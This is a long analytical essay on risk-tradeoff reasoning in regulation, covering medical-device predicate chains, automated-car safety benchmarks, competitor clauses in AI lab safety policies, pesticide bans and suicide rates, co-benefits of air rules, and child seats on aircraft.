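When Congress created the system in 1976, devices already on sale became the first predicates, mostly without a safety review. Each device the FDA clears can then serve as a predicate for another. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that the system could not reliably show that devices were safe and effective. It recommended replacing the system, but the FDA kept it.

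Small increases in risk compound along such a chain. If each of ten successive devices is 5 per cent riskier than its predicate, the tenth is about 63 per cent riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Testing each device against the one before is unlikely to reveal this. Suppose 4 per cent of the original implants fail within five years, and 4.2 per cent of the next version do. A trial would need about 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. By the tenth version, about 6.5 per cent would fail, and a trial against the original implant would need only about 1,200 patients in each group.

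Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials "biocreep", which can arise when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Risk can also drift down, since ten steps that each cut it by 5 per cent would lower it by 40 per cent in total. The test is weak because it limits the size of each step but not their sum.

The ASR XL hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had a metal ball moving in a metal cup, and wear between them released metal debris into the surrounding tissue. The FDA had cleared it through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. British registry data showed that around one in eight needed replacing within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips.

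In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's predicates back more than fifty years through dozens of earlier devices, including metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had since abandoned. The case shows that a long series of equivalence findings can end in a device that nobody has tested in patients. It does not fit the 5 per cent model exactly, because the ASR combined features from several predecessors and some of its faults were new.

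Kadakia and colleagues found in a 2023 *JAMA* study that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. This may be partly because some kinds of device are dangerous in every version. But the finding suggests that the FDA should look at a predicate's record, and in 2023 the agency proposed guidance that would steer manufacturers away from predicates with unresolved safety problems.

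A regulator can prevent drift by keeping one well-studied device as a permanent reference, or by requiring a full assessment after a set number of steps. A permanent reference becomes outdated when safer devices appear, so the regulator also needs to compare a new device with the best one available.

### Automated cars and the choice of human driver

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry held that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. The commission called this a *positive balance of risks*. If the balance is positive, some unavoidable accidents are no reason to keep the cars off the road. This net-risk test is less prone to the drift seen in devices, because a bad automated car does not lower the standard for the next one.

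The commission's test compares automated cars with human drivers, but a regulator can also choose when to allow the cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives would be saved by allowing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They repeated the comparison under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. In nearly all of these combinations, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over the long run, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

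Those figures come from scenarios, not crash records. The assumption is that automated cars already on the road keep improving and the public keeps accepting them. If early crashes led a government to ban these cars for a decade, the early start could increase deaths.

The "average human driver" in such comparisons includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. About 30 per cent of American road deaths occur in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, although such drivers account for a small share of miles driven. Suppose average driving causes 100 deaths over some distance, and removing drunk drivers would lower that to about 70. An automated car that is 10 per cent safer than average would cause 90 deaths, almost 30 per cent more than sober drivers would. A government looking at total deaths could still approve the car if it replaced a typical mix of drivers,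 but deaths would rise if it mostly replaced sober taxi drivers.

The strongest evidence from real roads concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

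The researchers took their human benchmark from police crash records in the cities where Waymo operates. They left out motorways, which the service hardly used at the time, and adjusted for its cars driving more in some parts of a city than in others. They also corrected the human figures for injury crashes not reported to the police. This makes the comparison much fairer than one with a national average. But the benchmark still describes the existing mix of human drivers and vehicles, not a sober driver in a new car.

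An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the vehicles. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than recent models with driver-assistance features. The stricter benchmark barely changed the result here, but a car only 10 per cent safer than average could turn out to be less safe than those recent models.

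Neither study establishes whether automated cars reduce deaths. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, also of RAND, calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. The estimated 85 per cent reduction in serious injuries is also based on few crashes, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

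### Marginal risk in AI policy

Judging an AI system by its marginal risk also means comparing it with what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to models that anyone can download. They argued that a model's ability to explain something dangerous is weak evidence of added risk if a search engine already provides the same explanation. Most of the studies they reviewed had not made that comparison and so could not establish how much risk the models added.

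The result of the comparison changes if "what already exists" includes other AI models. Each new model may add little to what models released a month earlier could do, even if the whole series adds a great deal to what people could do without AI. OpenAI used both kinds of baseline in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. To decide which dangers to track, it asked whether a harm was already possible with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI. That baseline stays fixed, just as a well-designed device test would compare each new hip implant with the original.

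OpenAI allowed the baseline for its safeguards to change with what other developers released. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

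These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, and the public announcement lets outsiders challenge the decision. But OpenAI made the judgement itself, and the least careful capable developer set the lower limit on safeguards. If that developer weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could follow with another small reduction in its own.

Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would require as its models became more capable. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

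Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in February 2026, gave competitors a larger role. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Its baseline for judging a pause was now a forecast of what its competitors would do, rather than a world in which everyone was equally cautious.

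The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a comparison for a narrower purpose. Developers who sign it can skip some checks, including independent outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, they must have no reason to expect materially different dangers from the new model, and it must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests. They must also know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

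The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the model's design and safeguards well, which usually means choosing one of its own. These conditions prevent developers from relying on a long chain of lightly checked models or on a comparison with a careless competitor's model. The allowance for older models is a weak point, much like the unreviewed devices of 1976, although a developer cannot use an older model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

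### "Others will build it anyway"

Developers who rely on competitor clauses are forecasting what would happen without their decision, which is the right kind of baseline. They need evidence for that forecast, which has to cover when a competitor would build a similar system, how capable it would be and how well protected it would be. If a competitor would release one six months later, the first developer's release still adds six months of exposure. It may also make the competitor hurry.

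That last effect is rarely a problem in ordinary regulation. A bacon producer's decision hardly changes what other producers do, so an analyst can treat the rest of the market as given. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and they watch one another closely, so a company's conduct helps determine the baseline it uses to excuse that conduct.

Critics say these clauses let each developer use the others' behaviour as an excuse for its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers can each release a dangerous system. One release creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each further release adds half a percentage point, so five releases create a 12 per cent chance. Each developer assumes that the other four will go ahead and correctly calculates that its own release adds half a point. The five assessments add up to 2.5 points and leave out the other 9.5, although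 there would be no risk if all five held back.

Developers can reply that holding back alone would not achieve this and might make things worse. Suppose the most careful of the five drops out, the others carry on, and the loss of its safety research and influence raises the total risk from 12 to 13 per cent. Dropping out then does net harm unless it persuades the others to stop. If it would either persuade all of them or none, the chance of success would have to exceed 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent, for dropping out to lower the expected risk, since success removes 12 points and failure adds one. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about how much one developer's restraint affects the rest, and a developer that never tests this has little basis for assuming that the effect is zero.

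The comparison also depends on who is deciding. A single company can choose only its own conduct and try to influence others. A government that could bind all five developers would be choosing between a 12 per cent risk and none, so it could not justify a release by saying that it adds only half a percentage point.

### Other routes to advanced AI

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, thinks much of the debate leaves out the most important alternatives. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she criticises people who see a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and a 30 per cent chance of utopia and conclude that AI is good on balance. She compares them to someone who drives to a new job at 200 miles an hour, with a 10 per cent chance of dying on the way and a 30 per cent chance that the job will transform their life. She says the sensible comparison for the driver is with going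 at a normal speed, and for AI it is between the current route to advanced systems and other routes.

If the driver in Grace's example has a 30 per cent chance of a transformed life despite a 10 per cent chance of dying first, then a driver who arrives alive has a one-in-three chance (0.30 ÷ 0.90). Driving safely therefore raises the chance from 30 to about 33 per cent, provided that the job is still open. Grace argues that people who expect the most from AI should for this reason be less willing to take a careless route to it. She also objects to the common question of how likely "doom" is, because it treats AI as a single thing with a fixed level of danger, when the probability depends on what people build and how.

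The point from the table of options for the contaminated food also applies here, where the two sides usually present only "go ahead" and "stop". Reviewers of dangerous pathogen research face a similar choice when a safer experiment could answer the same question.

Grace accepts that people can argue about whether every alternative is bad or impossible. A reader replied that he saw no equivalent of driving at a normal speed, because an attempted pause would make a less responsible organisation more likely to build superhuman AI. He thought unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but that the result would still be something like reckless driving.

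His objection is about which routes are feasible, and it does not justify the reasoning Grace criticises. If the only available improvement cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the current route is still worse than that improvement, however good it looks compared with having no AI. Anyone who claims that no safer route exists has to show this for particular alternatives, such as slower development, stronger safeguards before release or less general systems. They also have to say who could carry out each one, since several governments acting together may be able to take a route that no single company can.

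## Listing side effects in both directions

After fixing the baseline and the alternatives, an analyst lists the side effects of each alternative. An omitted effect counts as zero in the sum, however large it is. But no list can be complete, so the analyst has to decide where to stop looking. The people who make and review the list may also look harder for harms than for benefits, or the reverse.

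### Side effects in hospitals

Wiener compares regulation with medicine, where doctors call harm caused by treatment *iatrogenic* injury. His main evidence is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose researchers reviewed more than 30,000 patient records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. They found that care caused an injury in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. If those rates held nationwide, medical care would cause more than 150,000 deaths a year, about three times as many as road and workplace accidents combined. That comparison makes hospitals look worse than they are, because many of the patients were old or already very ill and might soon have died anyway.

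About 72 per cent of the injuries did not result from a doctor's error. Wiener mainly blames the way hospitals divide work. One specialist may prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy that another has recorded. He sees the same pattern in government. Congress passed a law on solid waste partly because its laws on clean air and clean water had left factories with more waste to bury. He suggests that government needs an equivalent of the family doctor, with the authority to look across agencies and settle conflicts between their rules.

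Hospital researchers can count outcomes patient by patient, but nobody keeps equivalent records for regulations. In 1998, Wiener called for studies of all the outcomes of risk regulation, good and bad.

### Where to stop

"Do no harm" is a poor stopping rule because, taken literally, it would forbid surgery. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom advised almost the opposite, that agencies should accept that they will neglect important consequences and rely on other agencies to deal with them. Wiener replies that this works only if everyone affected has some agency or pressure group to represent them.

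His own rule is to keep looking until studying the next effect would cost more than ignoring it. This resembles Sunstein's test for when an investigation is worthwhile, and it is circular in the same way. Wiener also points out that a remote effect can be larger than a direct one, so an analyst cannot safely stop at the first small effect. He adds that deciding how long to deliberate itself takes deliberation, and that this regress has no exact solution.

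He thinks agencies can still do better by working in stages. They can start with a rough guess at what a study might find, and later check whether such guesses predicted the results of full studies. They should also study a random sample of the effects they dismissed. If they study only the effects that worried them, they can find out which worries were unfounded but will miss any dangers they wrongly dismissed.

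### People who are missing from the discussion

Graham and Wiener attribute many gaps in the list to "omitted voice". A well-organised group asks a regulator to reduce a risk to its members. The solution moves some of the risk to people who are too scattered, poor or young to take part, so the regulator doesn't hear from them.

Wiener uses airbags as an example. By early 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. They passed a net-risk test, but many of the adults they saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt, while the children had no choice and no one lobbying for them. A less powerful airbag, or one that adjusts to the passenger, could keep much of the benefit and kill fewer children, but a regulator has no reason to look for such a design unless they list the children's deaths as a side effect.

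An analyst can guard against this by going through groups of people as well as types of hazard, checking what would change for each group and whether anyone has asked its members.

Wiener also describes a double standard of proof, an idea he takes from the political scientist Howard Margolis. Regulators may accept weak evidence that a target risk is serious but ignore a countervailing risk until there is hard evidence for it. If they assume the worst about the target risk alone, they can adopt a rule that raises total risk. Assuming the worst about both would be fairer, but Wiener prefers using the best available estimate of each.

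### The charge that analysts look only for harm

Rascoff and Revesz see a bias in the other direction, arguing that people who use risk tradeoff analysis find only countervailing risks because they look for nothing else. The economist Kip Viscusi urged agencies to consider the "broader effect" of their rules but meant only the harmful effects. Sunstein defined the problem as one risk rising when another falls. The bills that Congress considered in the 1990s mentioned "substitution risks" but never the corresponding benefits.

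They attribute this to the method's history. It became popular when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and again after Republicans won Congress in 1994, and both times its supporters wanted less regulation. Supporters found it especially useful where a statute barred agencies from weighing costs. Later users with different politics, including Sunstein, inherited a method that already left out the beneficial side effects of regulation.

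Rascoff and Revesz say the comparison with medicine has the same gap, because it overlooks drugs' good side effects. People took aspirin for pain and fever before doctors found that it also helps prevent heart attacks. Thalidomide was withdrawn in 1961 after causing severe birth defects, but American regulators approved it in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy. Drug companies must report adverse reactions quickly, but no comparable system collects unexpected benefits. Aspirin is the better example because the same person may get both benefits, whereas the pregnant women who took thalidomide for nausea gained nothing from its value to leprosy patients.

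Rascoff and Revesz accept that agencies tend to ignore side effects of both kinds, but they argue that the slant comes from the people who review the agencies' work. Since 1981 a White House office has checked major rules, mostly to stop those whose costs look too high. Its staff therefore had a reason to point out a harm that an agency had missed, but little reason to point out a missed benefit. Graham, newly in charge of the office, made a partial exception in September 2001 when he began sending "prompt letters" that suggested useful new rules. One of them urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats.

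The courts add to the slant in two ways. First, an agency must defend a rule with the reasons it gave when it made the rule, so a company can tell the judges about an overlooked harm, but the agency cannot answer with a benefit it also overlooked. Second, if the court cancels the rule, the older and usually weaker one returns while the agency reconsiders. A company that wants weaker regulation gains at once, while an environmental group that sues for a stricter rule may lose the improvement it already had. Rascoff and Revesz cite a study which found that agencies reaffirmed their original decision in only 20 to 25 per cent of the cases that courts sent back.

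These incentives are real, but Rascoff and Revesz do not count how often judges heard about harms and how often they heard about benefits. Courts also add less to the slant when they leave a rule in force while the agency reconsiders it, as they did with the ozone standard.

### Carbon monoxide from cars

The best example of a missed benefit is the limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. At idle, a typical 1989 car gave off less than a sixtieth as much carbon monoxide as a 1967 car.

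In *Unanticipated Benefits of Automotive Emission Control*, Mordecai Shelef (1992), a chemist at Ford, estimated the effect of emission controls on these deaths. Accidental deaths from exhaust halved to about 400 a year by 1987. Without the controls, he would have expected them to double as the numbers of people and cars grew, a difference of about 1,200 deaths a year. He also estimated about 1,400 fewer suicides. He compared these reductions with the fewer than 500 cancer deaths a year that cleaner outdoor air was expected to prevent by 2005, and concluded that the unplanned benefit was far larger than the planned one.

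Rascoff and Revesz give the saving as 25,000 lives a year, about ten times Shelef's figure. That can't be right, because it is close to the total number of American suicides per year at the time. The correct figure still supports their argument, but the error shows that ancillary benefits need checking as carefully as harms.

Shelef's estimate also has weaknesses. A simple before-and-after comparison gives only about 400 fewer accidental deaths, and the other 800 depend on his forecast that such deaths would have doubled without emission controls. Evidence from Britain, which had no such controls, gives the forecast some support. The British rate of accidental deaths from exhaust rose slightly between 1968 and 1984, while the American rate fell. Shelef also understates the intended benefit of the controls, because cleaner air prevents heart and lung disease as well as cancer.

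The estimate for suicides is less certain, because people who cannot use one method may use another. *Relationship between Vehicle Emissions Laws and Incidence of Suicide*, a study of Australian postcodes, estimated that 621 more people would have died by exhaust suicide between 2001 and 2006 if the share of cars built before 1986 had stayed at its 2001 level. That figure leaves out any increase in suicides by other methods. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that exhaust suicides fell in five of eight countries after cars became cleaner and rose in two. Suicides by other methods then fell in three countries and rose in two.

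Many countries removed the carbon monoxide from household gas between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the results give more reason for caution. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a review, found that suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries with usable figures, but that suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, by 25 to 66 per cent. Some of that rise may have had other causes.

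Even when people switch to another method, total suicide deaths can fall. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so an obstacle may delay an attempt until the crisis has passed, and that more people survive if the alternative method is less deadly. An analyst should therefore list the fall in exhaust suicides, subtract an estimate of the deaths among people who switched methods, and treat the remainder as less certain than the fall in accidents.

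### Are hidden benefits rarer than hidden harms?

Graham and Wiener had argued that good side effects would be less common than bad ones. Organised groups have a reason to push risks onto people who will not object, but regulators have no similar reason to create accidental benefits. Regulators who notice such a benefit will either ask the people who gain from it for political support, or narrow the rule so that nobody gains without giving something in return.

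Rascoff and Revesz reply that this applies only to harms that move to a different group of people, and not, for example, to nitrite, where the same bacon eaters face both cancer and botulism. Most rules also attract several opposing groups, so one group rarely controls the discussion. A group that wants a rule has good reason to choose a version that also benefits others, who may become allies. A regulator often cannot remove a side benefit. A power plant that switches from coal to gas to reduce acid rain will also emit less carbon dioxide.

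Their argument is stronger, though their point about allies partly supports Graham and Wiener. If supporters of a rule advertise its extra benefits, the effects that remain unlisted are more likely to be harms. This justifies searching hard for harms, but not ignoring benefits already found.

The size of each kind of effect also matters more than how common it is. Ten small harms may add up to less than one benefit as large as the carbon monoxide savings. Each side picks examples that suit it, so settling the question would take a random sample of rules, with all their effects measured afterwards.

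### DDT in South Africa

Pesticides have provided examples for both sides. In 1996 South Africa's malaria programme began replacing DDT, which it sprayed on the inside walls of houses, with pyrethroid insecticides. DDT persists in the environment and had turned up in breast milk. It also stained the walls, which some residents plastered over.

In 1999 researchers in KwaZulu-Natal, the province with the worst outbreak, found *Anopheles funestus* in sprayed houses. DDT had eliminated this mosquito, a very efficient carrier of malaria, from the country decades earlier. It had returned resistant to pyrethroids, but DDT still killed it. Reported malaria cases in South Africa rose from about 9,000 in 1995 to about 64,000 in 2000, when more than 400 people died. The programme brought back DDT that year, and cases fell to about 26,000 in 2001 and under 16,000 in 2002.

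DDT use was not the only thing that changed, so this is a less clear case of a countervailing risk than it looks. Cases had already reached about 27,000 in 1996, and much of that rise probably came too early for the new insecticide to have caused it. By 2000 the standard malaria drug was failing in most patients in KwaZulu-Natal, and floods early that year gave mosquitoes more places to breed. In 2001 the province introduced a much better drug. Spraying also began across the border in southern Mozambique, the source of many infections. In a 2005 article in *PLoS Medicine*, Barnes and colleagues attributed the province's recovery to the new drug and better mosquito control together.

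The presence of the resistant mosquito in sprayed houses is strong evidence that the switch made the epidemic worse, but the case numbers alone cannot show how much worse. Crediting DDT with the whole fall in cases after 2000 would repeat the mistake of treating a before-and-after comparison as proof of cause.

There was also evidence that the target risk was real. Bornman and colleagues reported in *BJU International* in 2010 that boys born to mothers from DDT-sprayed villages in Limpopo province had about 33 per cent higher odds of a urogenital birth defect than boys from unsprayed villages. The villages may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that DDT caused the defects, but a full list would include this possible harm.

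Nobody could easily have predicted that this particular mosquito would return, but insects often develop resistance, so an analyst could have listed "the replacement stops working" and arranged for regular tests of mosquitoes caught in sprayed houses. The people most at risk were mainly poor and rural, which fits Graham and Wiener's account of omitted voices.

### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates, largely because many people in farming areas poisoned themselves with pesticides. By 1995 the government had banned pesticides in the World Health Organization's most toxic classes, and in 1998 it banned the insecticide endosulfan. Gunnell and colleagues reported in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* in 2007 that the suicide rate had peaked at 47 per 100,000 people in 1995 and halved by 2005. The country had 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005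 than in the previous ten years.

They compared the fall with trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war, and none of these explained it. The evidence comes from a single country, with no control group, so better hospital care could account for some of the improvement. But hospital admissions for poisoning did not fall with the deaths. This suggests that people kept poisoning themselves but survived more often, as one would expect if less deadly products had replaced the banned ones.

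The bans also had a substitution effect. After the 1995 ban, endosulfan deaths at one provincial hospital rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. They fell to three over the three years after the government banned endosulfan too. If the government had stopped after the first ban, part of the gain would have been lost.

Later bans allow a direct check on whether people switched to other methods. The government phased out three more pesticides, including the weedkiller paraquat, between 2008 and 2011. Knipe, Gunnell and Eddleston reported in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2017 that between 2011 and 2015 pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, while all suicides fell from 18.3 to 14.3. Suicides by other methods therefore rose from 9.8 to 10.1. Even if the bans caused all of that rise, it offset about 7 per cent of the fall in pesticide suicides (0.3 ÷ 4.3).

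The obvious countervailing risk was a loss of food. Manuweera and colleagues reported in *Environmental Health Perspectives* in 2008 that they found no drop in crop yields coinciding with the earlier bans. National averages could hide losses on particular farms, and better seed or weather could have masked a small effect, but a large one would probably have been visible.

In 2021 Sri Lanka imposed a much broader ban, stopping imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides almost overnight. The next main rice harvest was more than a third smaller, and by then the government had reversed most of the policy. Lack of fertiliser probably caused most of the loss, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of banning a few very toxic products when farmers have substitutes.

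### A European ban that changed what farmers sprayed

In 2013 the European Union restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. Farmers had mostly used them to coat seeds. Kathage and colleagues surveyed growers of maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers in seven countries and published the results in *Pest Management Science* in 2018. In five of the eight regional cases, farmers used more insecticides on soil or leaves, mainly pyrethroids. In four cases, they switched to untreated seed.

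This is good evidence of substitution, though it relies on farmers' own reports, and pests vary from year to year. It does not show that the restriction failed, because the survey did not measure harm to bees or people, and some farmers also began to inspect their fields more often, which could reduce unnecessary spraying. A list that includes the extra pyrethroids but leaves out the inspections would have the slant that Rascoff and Revesz describe.

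### The dispute over fine particles

In American air regulation, ancillary benefits, which agencies call *co-benefits*, are often larger than the benefits a rule was written to produce. Fine particles from burning fuel get deep into the lungs and cause heart and lung disease. Equipment that removes another pollutant often removes these particles too.

In 2011 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, at an expected cost of $9.6 billion a year. The only mercury benefit it expressed in money was preventing IQ loss among some children whose families eat fish they catch themselves, which it valued at $4–6 million. But it also estimated that the rule would reduce fine particles enough to prevent between 4,200 and 11,000 early deaths a year, which brought the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Whether the estimated benefits exceeded the cost depended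 almost entirely on whether the EPA counted the reduction in particles.

Critics objected that the EPA already had a separate standard for fine particles and should use that if particles were the real concern. If that standard would have removed the same particles anyway, their removal belongs in the baseline and shouldn't count as a benefit of the mercury rule. If a direct limit on particles would save as many lives at lower cost, it belongs among the alternatives. But neither possibility justifies ignoring deaths that only the mercury rule would prevent.

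The critics also doubted the estimates for places where the air is already fairly clean, because fewer studies cover such low levels of pollution. This is a reason to use a wide range of estimates. The EPA's low estimate of the rule's benefits could have been almost four times too high before the costs exceeded the benefits (37 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 3.9).

The EPA's position changed with each new administration. In 2020 it gave the co-benefits little weight and found the mercury rule unjustified, although it left the limits in place. In 2023 it reversed that finding. In November 2025 it asked a court to strike down the tighter standard for fine particles that it had adopted the year before. That request weakens the argument that particles should be regulated only through their own standard.

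The EPA went further in January 2026, when it decided to stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, whether or not they were a rule's main target. It cited uncertainty, as it had in 2003 over ozone and skin cancer, but it kept reporting compliance costs in dollars, and those are forecasts too. In both cases, the effect it set aside counted against its decision.

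### A parity check

Rascoff and Revesz conclude that agencies should treat good and bad side effects in the same way, as the White House's Circular A-4 has since instructed. This means searching equally hard for both and holding them to the same standard of proof. An example shows how much the standard matters. Suppose a rule would prevent 10 deaths a year from its target risk. It also has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a substitute that kills 200 people a year, and a 40 per cent chance of preventing 60 deaths a year from another pollutant. The expected side effects are 20 extra deaths a year from the substitute and 24 fewer from the other pollutant.

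| Side effects the analyst counts | Net change in deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Both, weighted by probability | 20 − 10 − 24 = −14 |
| The possible harm, but only benefits that are more likely than not | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| The possible benefit, but only harms that are more likely than not | −10 − 24 = −34 |
| Only effects that are more likely than not | −10 |

An opponent of the rule could use the second row to reject it, and a supporter could use the third to exaggerate its value. The last row treats both kinds of effect equally but is still unreliable. If the substitute would kill 400 people instead of 200, the expected result would be a net increase of 6 deaths, but the last row would still show a decrease of 10. Parity therefore works best when the analyst weights uncertain effects by their probability instead of dropping them.

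Before finishing the list, the analyst can ask of each omitted effect whether they would still have left it out if it had pointed the other way. If a harm was too speculative to include, a benefit with equally weak evidence should be left out too. It helps to have someone who disagrees with the likely decision do this check, and to publish the omitted effects with the reasons for leaving them out. The list doesn't need equal numbers of harms and benefits. If a careful search finds five harms and no benefits, the analyst should report that.

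## Predicting how people and firms will respond

Many of the side effects analysts list happen only if people change what they do. The result of a pesticide ban depends on what farmers spray instead, and closing a nuclear plant adds to air pollution only if the utility burns coal in its place. *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation* (Arnold, 1995) gives the example of small water companies. If purity rules make their water too expensive, some households may switch to private wells, which could be more dangerous.

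To forecast a response, an analyst works out whose costs, convenience or sense of danger a rule would change, and what those people could do instead, including going without. The analyst then multiplies the share of people who would switch by the difference in risk between the two choices. The share is usually the least certain number, so it helps to calculate its break-even value before looking for evidence on whether the true share is higher or lower. Arnold agrees that many rules cost more than they are worth, but he warns that tracing their effects on risk takes much more work than supporters of risk-risk analysis seem to admit.

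### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two can fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. An adult cannot hold on to a child in a serious crash, so safety groups have asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require child seats. But parents would usually have to buy a ticket for the place a child seat takes up, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous except on short trips.

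Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving for the rule to cause more deaths than it prevented. From 1982 to 2001, American airlines had 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, about 30 per cent of them (8.3) in crashes that somebody survived. They assumed that in such a crash a child in a child seat has half the average passenger's risk of dying, and a child on a lap has 1.25 times the average. Child seats would therefore prevent 0.75 × 8.3 = 6.2 deaths per 100 million infant boardings, or about 0.4 deaths a year at 6.5 million infant boardings a year.

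For the roads, they assumed that a family drives an extra 300 miles for each flight it gives up. The national average was 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. They multiplied this by 1.5 because a family car carries more people than average, and by 0.294 because parents travelling with small children tend to be sober, about 30 years old and on safer roads. For every 100 million infant boardings that families replace with driving:

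- road deaths rise by 300 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.294 = 198
- air deaths fall by 3 × 27.7 = 83, because a family of three no longer flies
- total deaths rise by 198 − 83 = 115

The rule raises total deaths if more than 5.4 per cent of families switch (6.2 ÷ 115). An analyst who forgot that these families also avoid the risk of flying would put the break-even share too low, at 3.1 per cent (6.2 ÷ 198).

Newman and colleagues then varied their assumptions. The break-even share rose to about 13 per cent if the average drive was 200 miles, and to about 12 per cent if parents had a fifth of the average driver's risk. It fell to about 1 per cent if parents were average drivers. The researchers concluded that the share was unlikely to exceed 15 per cent. But two assumptions can be wrong at once. If the average drive was 200 miles and parents were also the safest drivers, road deaths would rise by only 90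 and total deaths by 7, and the break-even share would be about 90 per cent. That combination is extreme, but it shows that changing one assumption at a time can make a result look more certain than it is.

They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving. The FAA did, most recently in its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011). Buying a ticket for the infant would raise the average family's travel costs by 45 per cent. The agency assumed that a third of families would then drive on trips under 500 miles, but only 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, about 14 per cent would switch. Over ten years, these families would drive 6.4 billion extra miles and 72 more people would die, while child seats would save perhaps one infant.

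The 14 per cent is largely guesswork. The FAA based it on the share of all travellers who drive each distance, but these families have already chosen to fly, often because they are in a hurry or dislike long drives. The FAA also miscalculated the drivers' risk when it multiplied the road death rate by 0.53 to allow for careful parents, a figure it credited to Newman and colleagues. In their paper, 0.53 is the adjustment for rural interstate roads, which the FAA had already accounted for by using interstate death rates. Newman and colleagues' adjustments for age and sobriety (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) would have given about 57 deaths instead of 72.

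Neither problem changes the conclusion, because flying had become much safer. The FAA counted 25 deaths per 100 million airline occupants in 1987–1994 but 0.3 in the four years before its 2011 paper. It found no infant death since 1994 that a child seat would have prevented. By its figures, each percentage point of families who switch to driving adds about five road deaths in ten years (72 ÷ 14.2). If the rule saves one life in that time, the break-even share is about 0.2 per cent. It would be only 1 per cent even if the agency had overestimated the road deaths fivefold.

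### A test of the forecast that could not detect the effect

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and has no power to make rules, rejected this reasoning. Its staff's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) examined the period from 2000 to 2002, when airline boardings fell by 8.3 per cent, mainly because of the attacks of September 2001. Deaths of children under five in vehicles also fell over that period, from 539 to 472. The staff concluded that there was no evidence of added risk to young children.

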